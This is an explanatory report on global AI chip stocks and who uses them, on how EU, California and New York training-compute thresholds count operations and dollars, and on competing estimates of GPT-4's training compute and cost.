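| Nvidia | Reported revenue from computing products, divided by estimated prices | Prices, and which chips made up the revenue |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier Broadcom, divided by a modeled price | Google's share of that revenue, and Broadcom's profit margin |
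| Amazon | The company's own count of its Trainium2 chips | Older and newer chips |
| AMD | Data center revenue and company comments, divided by estimated prices | How much of the revenue came from AI chips |
| Huawei | Counts by outside analysts | The analysts disagree |
| Cambricon | Units and revenue in the annual report | The speed of the chip |

Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the total. Its revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI attributes 95 to 99 percent of such revenue to hardware, and about 80 percent of the hardware revenue in that period to the H100 and the similar H200. It puts the average price of these chips at around $28,200. A rough calculation from these figures gives 2.8 million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for calendar 2024, which use a more detailed version of the same method, add up to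 2.7 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. He counted each Blackwell as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the Blackwell total is 3 million by the usual count. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell figure was 15 percent too low, which is respectable for an outside estimate.

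Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a figure of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of Amazon's data centers. A month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. The estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, while most of the database's 90 percent ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central estimate. Epoch AI had warned that its Amazon estimate was its weakest. Because a Trainium2 counts as only about two thirds of an H100, the error came to roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of the world total at the time.

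Even the price of Google's chips, called TPUs, is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the seventh generation costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make and adds a profit margin of around 60 percent, which gives a price to Google of about $12,000. Each chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, so Google pays roughly $5,200 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $25,000 for an actual H100. The gap overstates Google's advantage because the TPU price leaves out the cost of Google's own design work, but a dollar Google spends on TPUs still clearly buys a different amount of computation than a dollar spent on Nvidia chips.

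### The world total and how fast it grows

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported the first total from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's later documentation puts sales at more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million cumulatively. These figures leave out smaller designers, whose chips Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, and don't subtract chips that have gone out of service.

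The latest growth estimate, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on October 29, 2026, is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023, when the H100 was new, at roughly sixfold. Its earlier figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is for the total accumulated stock, not new sales, so the difference between 3.3 and 2.5 does not by itself show a slowdown.

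The 20 million total is already well out of date. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. If 2026 sales were 2.5 times those of 2025, they would come to at least 25 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to around 45 million. This is a simple extrapolation, not an estimate published by Epoch AI.

All these totals count delivered chips, including those not yet running. Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes between 1.5 and 6 months to start running after delivery. Because the fleet is growing so fast, a large share of its chips are always new. For Google at the end of 2025, the lag implies that about 69 percent of the chips it owned were running, with a range of 55 to 88 percent.

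### Who uses the chips

Owning chips and using them are different things. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, owned almost none and rented what they used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), first published in September, estimates how much each leading developer had at its disposal at the end of 2025:

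| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |

The ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable because it starts from the company's own statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of power. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, and a GB200 draws 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. So 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales with a delay. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64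 million, close to the power-based estimate.

Anthropic's figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic, its competitor, had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison, so Epoch AI widened the range. The figures for Google and Meta depend on how each company divides its chips between AI research and other uses, such as choosing which ads to show. Neither company publishes that split, and Epoch AI calls its assumption for Meta "vibe-sy."

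The four estimates total 5.5 million, a little over a quarter of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. If Google's 69 percent held worldwide, the labs' share of the capacity actually running would be about 40 percent. Either way, most of the world's AI computing power was going to something other than building and running the best-known models, which agrees with the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*.

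### When memory is the limit

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, but a lot of inference is limited by memory speed. Suppose a single H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 21 milliseconds at the H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic is 2 × 70 billion operations, which takes 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s but the same memory speed would be no faster.

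Operators get around this by serving many users at once, because one reading of the parameters can serve them all. In this example, with about 295 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for every token in each user's conversation. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, these take about 0.16 megabytes per token in 8 bits. The parameters leave only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory free, enough for about 61,000 tokens. With 295 users, each would get roughly 200 tokens, enough for only a very short conversation.

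Operators therefore spread large models over many chips, so the speed of the links between chips also limits performance. AI agents make the shortage worse because their conversations run so long. SemiAnalysis notes that the stored results can outgrow the chip's own memory, forcing operators to move some of them to slower memory or disks.

The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic speed is almost the same as the H100's, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. The H20 is a more extreme case. It counts as only 0.15, but its memory runs at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's. An H20 could match or beat an H100 at generating text for a few users at a time, though it would be far behind in training.

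Rubin's 8-bit speed overstates its gain over the H100 on work limited by memory. Its 8-bit arithmetic is 8.8 times as fast, but its memory is only 5.7 times as fast by Nvidia's page for the full rack (19.2 terabytes per second), or 6.6 times by the page for eight-chip servers (22 terabytes per second). In 8 bits, a Rubin chip would need to serve 400 to 460 users at once before arithmetic became the limit, compared with 295 for the H100. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and the links between chips (listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). By that measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

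## Laws that set thresholds in operations or dollars

Export controls regulate chips by their speed, while laws on AI models use the number of operations performed in training, regardless of the chips. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, falls between the two. The laws also differ in which operations they count, and this can determine whether a law applies to a model near the threshold.

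### The European Union's count

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," chiefly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive body), evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but not these rules.

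Article 3 of the Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, so the definition, read literally, would include steps that involve no calculation. The usual ways of estimating training compute ignore those steps. The definition leaves out arithmetic on whole numbers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so in practice they set the rules. They offer the two methods already applied to Llama: six operations per parameter per training token for large dense models, or chips × time × peak throughput × utilization. The Act doesn't say whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, but the six-operation rule counts it as two, which in practice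 settles the question. Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, provided they document their assumptions.

Thirty percent is a demanding standard, and the Commission's own examples may not meet it. One example is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilization and estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The chip-hours for Llama 3.1 8B implied only 14 percent utilization, which would lower the estimate to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

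A footnote on when the six-operation rule applies also seems to contain a mistake. It counts a model as large enough if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens, which is true of practically every language model. The test should use the length of the list of numbers that represents each token instead of the number of parameters, as the attention calculation for Llama showed. Llama 3.1 405B easily passes the footnote's test with inputs of 131,072 tokens, but attention would add 67 percent to the rule's total, more than twice the permitted error.

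The Commission's general principle is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The total includes:

- pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters;
- generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access, including data the developer discards (if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count);
- the earlier training of any model whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as a starting point.

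Developers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- testing the model;
- experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something;
- training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

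The guidelines do not list reinforcement learning, but its parameter updates clearly count. The attempts a model generates during this training are effectively private synthetic data, so the operations that produce them should count too, although the guidelines do not explicitly include them.

A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It applies to models that generate text, speech, images or video, but a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as the compute typically used to train a model with about a billion parameters, but size and compute are only loosely related. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters is above the threshold and one with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model was trained on 11 times as many tokens.

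### The American count

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations entered American law through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They take effect on January 1, 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as bringing the act into line with California's law.

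California and New York now define a frontier model in almost identical terms (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archived copy of the statute; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both describe a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

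The American laws count integer operations, which the EU's definition leaves out, so a developer cannot escape the American laws by training with whole numbers. Few developers would want to train that way, because Nvidia's latest chips are slow at integer arithmetic.

Neither state's definition includes a formula, an error margin or a list of exclusions. Neither specifies whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, so a model at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations under the usual convention of two would be at 7.5 × 10²⁵ under the other, which is below the threshold. New York's Department of Financial Services could resolve such questions through its power to make rules under the act.

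None of these laws adjusts for number format. The Commission tells developers to count every operation the same regardless of precision, and the state definitions do not mention precision. A 4-bit multiplication therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, whereas the export controls multiply speed by the number of bits. If a developer switches from 16 to 8 bits and finishes the same operations in half the time, its total does not change.

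### One invented model under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. These include 1 trillion tokens that the developer kept from 4 trillion written by an older model of the same size. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates another 4 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 1 trillion of them. The amounts for experiments and testing below are also invented.

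| Activity | FLOP | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Counted if private | Not mentioned |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Probably counted | Counted |
| Training on those attempts | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | Counted | Counted |
| Recomputing intermediate results in pretraining | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Not counted | Not mentioned |
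| Failed experiments | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Testing | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Pretraining alone is below the EU's threshold, but data generation and reinforcement learning bring the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer has to notify the Commission. The guidelines expect developers to estimate the total before pretraining starts, and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold.

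The result could change without any change to the model. If the attempts generated in reinforcement learning did not count, the total would be 9.8 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply. Publishing the synthetic data would have the same effect, at least on a literal reading, because the operations that produced it would no longer count.

A developer that reported only the pretraining figure would be off by 26 percent, which is within the margin of error the guidelines permit. But the guidelines allow that margin because compute is hard to estimate, so it doesn't cover leaving out work that the developer knows should count.

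If both models were ten times as large, with 1 trillion parameters each, and the numbers of tokens stayed the same, pretraining and reinforcement learning would come to 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Including the synthetic data would raise the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶. The statutes support either counting the generation of that data as part of the computing power used to train the model or excluding it because it took place before the "original training run".

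When another company fine-tunes a model that is already above 10²⁶ operations, the original total counts toward the modified model, which is therefore also a frontier model. But the company becomes a "frontier developer," with duties of its own, only if it used or intends to use that much computing power itself.

### Thresholds in dollars

Earlier versions of the American rules also set a threshold in dollars. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The developer would reasonably estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The RAISE Act originally combined the same two thresholds, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

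California's pricing rule would have fixed whose price applied and when. A developer that owned its chips would have used the market rent on the day training began. But rents for an H100 ranged from about $2 to $12 per hour in September 2026, depending on the product, and the rule did not specify which products to average. At 40 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which gives:

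| Rent per H100-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | $842 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| $2.50 | $176 million | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| $1.42 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

The law applied only to models that passed both tests, so the dollar test would make no difference at rents above $1.42. At lower rents, it would let a developer use more operations before the law applied, up to 1.4 × 10²⁶ at $1.00.

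Faster chips have the same effect as lower rents. At the same utilization, Nvidia's Rubin would need 17 million chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations, so the dollar test would begin to matter once its rent fell below $5.76 per hour. Training in 8 bits on an H100, again at 40 percent of peak, would raise the break-even rent from $1.42 to $2.85. Number format thus affects whether a training run meets a dollar threshold, but not its count of operations. Rents can also rise, as they did for the H100 in the winter of 2025–26, which lowers the number of operations needed to reach the dollar threshold.

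California and New York now use revenue instead. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this test replaced a definition based on compute in New York. Only large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's civil penalties apply only to them. Small companies will therefore avoid the heaviest duties when cheaper chips allow them to train models above 10²⁶ operations, as will a company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue.

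A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes a statement that companies above the bill's compute threshold are "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. That is fair while renting chips for the final run alone costs $176 million, but it will become less accurate as chips improve. The EU's presumption applies above 10²⁵ operations and has no dollar test. Reaching that threshold costs about $18 million at $2.50 per H100-hour.

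### Is compute a good first filter?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for these laws. It argues that regulators need an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, ideally before training is finished, but does not claim that a model becomes dangerous at a particular number of operations. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also tends to rise with capability, and because it costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers. Capability tests would indicate risk better, but they require a trained model. Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger notification and testing, and use the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs.

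Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, consider the thresholds arbitrary and argue that small models can be as capable as large ones in risky areas. In one of their examples, an image model with 170 million parameters beat a 3-billion-parameter model by 8 points at outlining objects in pictures. This is weak evidence against a filter for general-purpose models, since a specialized model will often beat a general-purpose one at its specialty. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are dangerous and leave them partly to other laws.

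Gupta and colleagues also describe image classifiers whose accuracy rose from 81.8 to 84.4 percent in less than a year while the operations required fell by 42 percent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. These must be operations per image, because training such a model takes many orders of magnitude more. The figures therefore measure the compute needed to run a classifier, not the training compute that the laws' thresholds are based on.

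Gupta and colleagues are still right that developers keep learning to get the same capability from less training compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, warned in 2024 that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete, and CERRE, a Brussels think tank, made a similar criticism of the AI Act in 2025. Heim and Koessler reply that the change is gradual and that regulators can update the threshold. They admit that it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it lets smaller companies reach the threshold.

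Heim and Koessler also advised counting only pretraining, for three reasons: research on how capability grows with compute dealt with pretraining, later stages added little (usually around 1 percent and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of), and repeated fine-tuning by many companies would be impractical to track. The second reason no longer holds for every model. Reinforcement learning for Beam took more than twice as many chip-hours as pretraining. In the invented example, reinforcement learning adds 17 percent to the operations, and counting only pretraining would keep that model below the EU's threshold. The third reason is still a good one, especially for models that their developers update every few weeks.

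Distillation is a more serious problem for the filter. A model trained on the outputs of a much larger one can acquire some of the larger model's abilities with little compute, but the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. Two models with the same official total could therefore differ greatly in ability.

Under the AI Act, training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The guidelines treat "most advanced" as a moving standard, so this argument should become easier to make over time for a model only slightly above 10²⁵. The developer's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

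France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold itself, and a review is among its 2026 priorities (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). As of April 2026, it had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to change the state's definition. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

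## GPT-4: several prices for one training run

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety as reasons (quoted in *GPT 4*, a reference page on the model). OpenAI didn't publish the cost either, so outside estimates depend on leaks, and the most detailed ones go back to a single firm.

### Estimating the operations

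In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a paywalled report on GPT-4, and its contents soon leaked. According to Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, which reposts the text, OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilization. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the middle of each range gives:

25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × (312 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

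SemiAnalysis put GPT-4's training compute at 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leak also contained enough detail to calculate this from the model's design. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists 1.8 trillion parameters, 13 trillion training tokens and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token. Two experts have 222 billion parameters in total, for which the 6ND rule gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach 2.15 × 10²⁵, the parts of the model that every token passes through would need another 54 billion parameters, which is plausible.

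The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because SemiAnalysis may have calculated one from the other. A year later, SemiAnalysis's *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gave the same operation count and duration but only about 20,000 chips. With 5,000 fewer chips, utilization would have to be 40 to 44 percent instead of 32 to 36. SemiAnalysis probably started with the operation count and then calculated the utilization needed to match it to the hardware figures.

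Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and duration that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its sources differ on how precise that figure is. Under the "speculative" grade in Epoch AI's guide, the range is 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP instead labels the figure "low-precision," which is one step better than speculative on that list. If that label corresponds to the guide's middle grade, the estimate is good to within a factor of 10, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶. Even that range extends well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

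For some models, no hardware details have leaked, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses each curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, then takes the median across tests. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which raise their scores by using more compute at inference.

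Other compute estimates start from the training cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI converted that into 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute figure cannot be used to check the cost. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range based partly on satellite images, and a training run of 90 to 165 days. Multiplied together, these ranges give 86 million to 396 million chip-hours.

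Mistakes in estimating GPT-4's compute can also affect estimates for other models. The developer Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, because Inflection had reported that much for an earlier, weaker model.

### Buying the cluster

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, priced the GPT-4 run in several ways. The largest figure is the purchase price of the hardware:

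Purchase price = (price per chip) × (server factor) × (network factor) × (number of chips)

Cottier and colleagues put the cost of buying GPT-4's training hardware at $800 million, which someone had to commit before training could start. Hardware prices give a similar total. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. A complete eight-chip server cost 1.66 times as much as its chips alone, and the network connecting the servers multiplied the cost by another 1.23. That makes about $30,600 per chip, or $770 million for 25,000 chips. Neither total includes the building, its power supply or interest on loans.

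### Charging the run for part of it

The method that Cottier and colleagues prefer charges the run only for the value the hardware lost while the run was using it, plus electricity. They assume that a chip's value falls by 28 percent a year, in line with how fast newer chips improve the amount of computation a dollar buys. The formula is:

Hardware cost ≈ (value per chip when training starts) × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

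There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss before compounding, which reduces it to 28 percent over a full year. For 25,000 chips running for 95 days, the calculation goes as follows:

- The model treats A100s as available from August 2020, 90 days after their release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so it started around May, when the chips were about 1.75 years old and worth 57 percent of their price, or $17,400 each.
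- At that value, a chip loses about $5,600 a year, or $0.64 an hour. The run took 57 million chip-hours, which gives $37 million.
- An eight-chip A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips average 75 percent of their maximum power and that cooling and power distribution add 10 percent. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity comes to $3 million.

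The total is $40 million, the same as the published estimate. It depends heavily on the age of the chips, which had lost 43 percent of their value before training began. The total excludes that loss. The same run on new chips would have cost $64 million in hardware alone.

### Renting it

The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a price per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis assumed about $1 per chip-hour and got $63 million. At exactly $1, 57 million chip-hours would cost $57 million, so the difference is presumably due to rounded inputs. Cottier and colleagues use the public prices of the developer's likely cloud provider, which for OpenAI is Microsoft. They normally choose the rate for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested showed that large customers can pay much less than the list price.

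Renting costs about twice the amortized amount on average across the models studied. At that ratio, renting the chips for GPT-4 would cost about $80 million, or $1.40 per chip-hour, compared with $0.70 for the chips' lost value and electricity. Rent also covers the building, maintenance, staff, idle time and profit, which the amortized figure leaves out. The chips' owner also has to recover their full purchase price, including the part that the amortized method treats as lost before the run began. Public rental prices overstate what developers pay if they own their chips or have private agreements.

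The authors could compare their estimates with reported costs for only two models, both far smaller than GPT-4:

| Model | Reported cost | Rental estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM-176B (a research collaboration) | About $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million |

The rental method came much closer to the cost of OPT-175B, while amortization came somewhat closer to BLOOM's cost, which is itself a share of a project grant. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortization for the largest models. That makes sense for a developer that owns its chips, but OpenAI was using Microsoft's, so the $40 million is better read as the cost to the machines' owner than as what OpenAI paid.

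The rental price of a training run also depends on the date. The leaked SemiAnalysis text estimated that 8,192 H100s could already repeat GPT-4's training in 55 days for about $21 million. That would require running the H100s at 56 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, well above what Meta achieved when training Llama, so the estimate either assumed 8-bit arithmetic or was optimistic. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft data center in Atlanta could do 23 runs of this size every month.

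### Staff, and Altman's "more than" $100 million

The amortized hardware cost rises from under $40 million to $90 million when it includes experiments and other development work as well as the final run. Cottier and colleagues also estimated staff costs for GPT-4 and three other models, using the number of people credited on each model (284 for GPT-4), the share of working time each person spent on it, the length of the project and the pay. For GPT-4, they assumed a typical contributor spent 20 percent of their time on the model, with a range of 5 to 80 percent. Median pay was $330,000 a year, including company shares.

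Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of total development cost for the four models, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. If GPT-4's hardware cost $90 million, its full development would have cost roughly $140 million to $190 million at those hardware shares.

| Price | What it includes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the cluster | Chips, servers and network, all reusable | $800 million |
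| Amortized cost, final run | Lost hardware value and electricity | $40 million |
| Rent at $1 per chip-hour | Everything the cloud provider supplies | $63 million |
| Rent at twice amortized cost | The same, at public prices | About $80 million |
| Amortized hardware, all development | Final run, experiments and other computing | $90 million |
| All development with staff | The above, plus energy, pay and shares | $140–190 million |

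OpenAI's only public figure came from its chief executive, Sam Altman. Asked at an MIT event whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he replied that it had cost more, without elaborating (TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Meyer (2024) noted in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that this was vague. The remark fits both the cost of full development with staff and the purchase price well. It could even fit the amortized cost of the final run, because Cottier and colleagues consider such estimates accurate only to within 0.3 to 4 times the stated value, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

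### Where the component shares come from

The main sample consists of 41 models released between October 2015 and December 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it appeared. The first version of the study, summarized in Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, had 45. On average, amortized hardware and energy costs divide as follows:

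- AI chips: 44 percent
- The rest of the server, including the seller's markup: 29 percent
- The network between servers: 17 percent
- Energy: 9 percent

The three hardware shares follow almost entirely from two assumptions. One is that the network always makes up 19 percent of a cluster's price, a figure based on an Nvidia reference design. The other is the ratio of server price to chip price, which comes from just three Nvidia products. Applying these two ratios to the 91 percent that isn't energy gives 45, 29 and 17 percent. The shares are reasonable for a typical Nvidia cluster, but they are not evidence of how costs varied between models. The study's abstract gives lower shares for servers (15–22 percent) and the network (9–13 percent) because the total used there includes staff.

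Google's chips are harder to price because Google does not sell its TPUs. Cottier and colleagues based a low estimate on the cost of manufacturing an H100 and a high one on the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. For the 2021 TPU, these were $2,203 and $12,119. They used the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the two, about $5,200.

The imputed price matters most for Gemini Ultra, Google's competitor to GPT-4. The study estimates that its final run cost $30 million, three quarters of GPT-4's cost, although Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.4 times as many operations. If nearly all of that $30 million is hardware, the estimate would be about $13 million at the low chip price and about $70 million at the high one. This method therefore cannot establish whether Google trained the larger model for less. Leaving out the models with imputed prices raises the measured growth in training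 costs from 2.4-fold to about threefold a year.

### Three years or six

The cost of the GPT-4 run also depends on how long the hardware stays useful. Accountants call an even split over its expected life straight-line depreciation. The run occupied the $800 million cluster for 95 days:

- Over three years (1,095 days), its share is $69 million.
- Over six years (2,190 days), its share is $35 million.

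The six-year figure is close to the $37 million from the declining-value method, though mainly because the chips were already well into their second year. Cottier and colleagues found that using rates of decline at the two ends of the plausible range changed costs by only about −15 and +10 percent on average. With a faster decline, chips lose more of their value during a run but are worth less when it starts. Straight-line depreciation has no such offset, so doubling the assumed life halves the cost.

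### The same choice in company accounts

Cloud companies choose a depreciation period for hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment. According to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, from February 2026, they depreciate much of what they buy, including AI chips, over five or six years. Meta depreciated servers and network equipment over four to five years until 2024, then extended the period for some of them to 5.5 years from January 2025. Meta said the longer lives added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings, which totaled $60.5 billion.

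Assuming a longer useful life for equipment moves expense into later years without changing the total, which matters most when spending is growing. A company that buys the same amount of equipment every year eventually reports the same annual depreciation whether it assumes a three-year or a six-year life. If its purchases double every year, annual depreciation is 58 percent of the current year's purchases with a three-year life and 33 percent with a six-year life.

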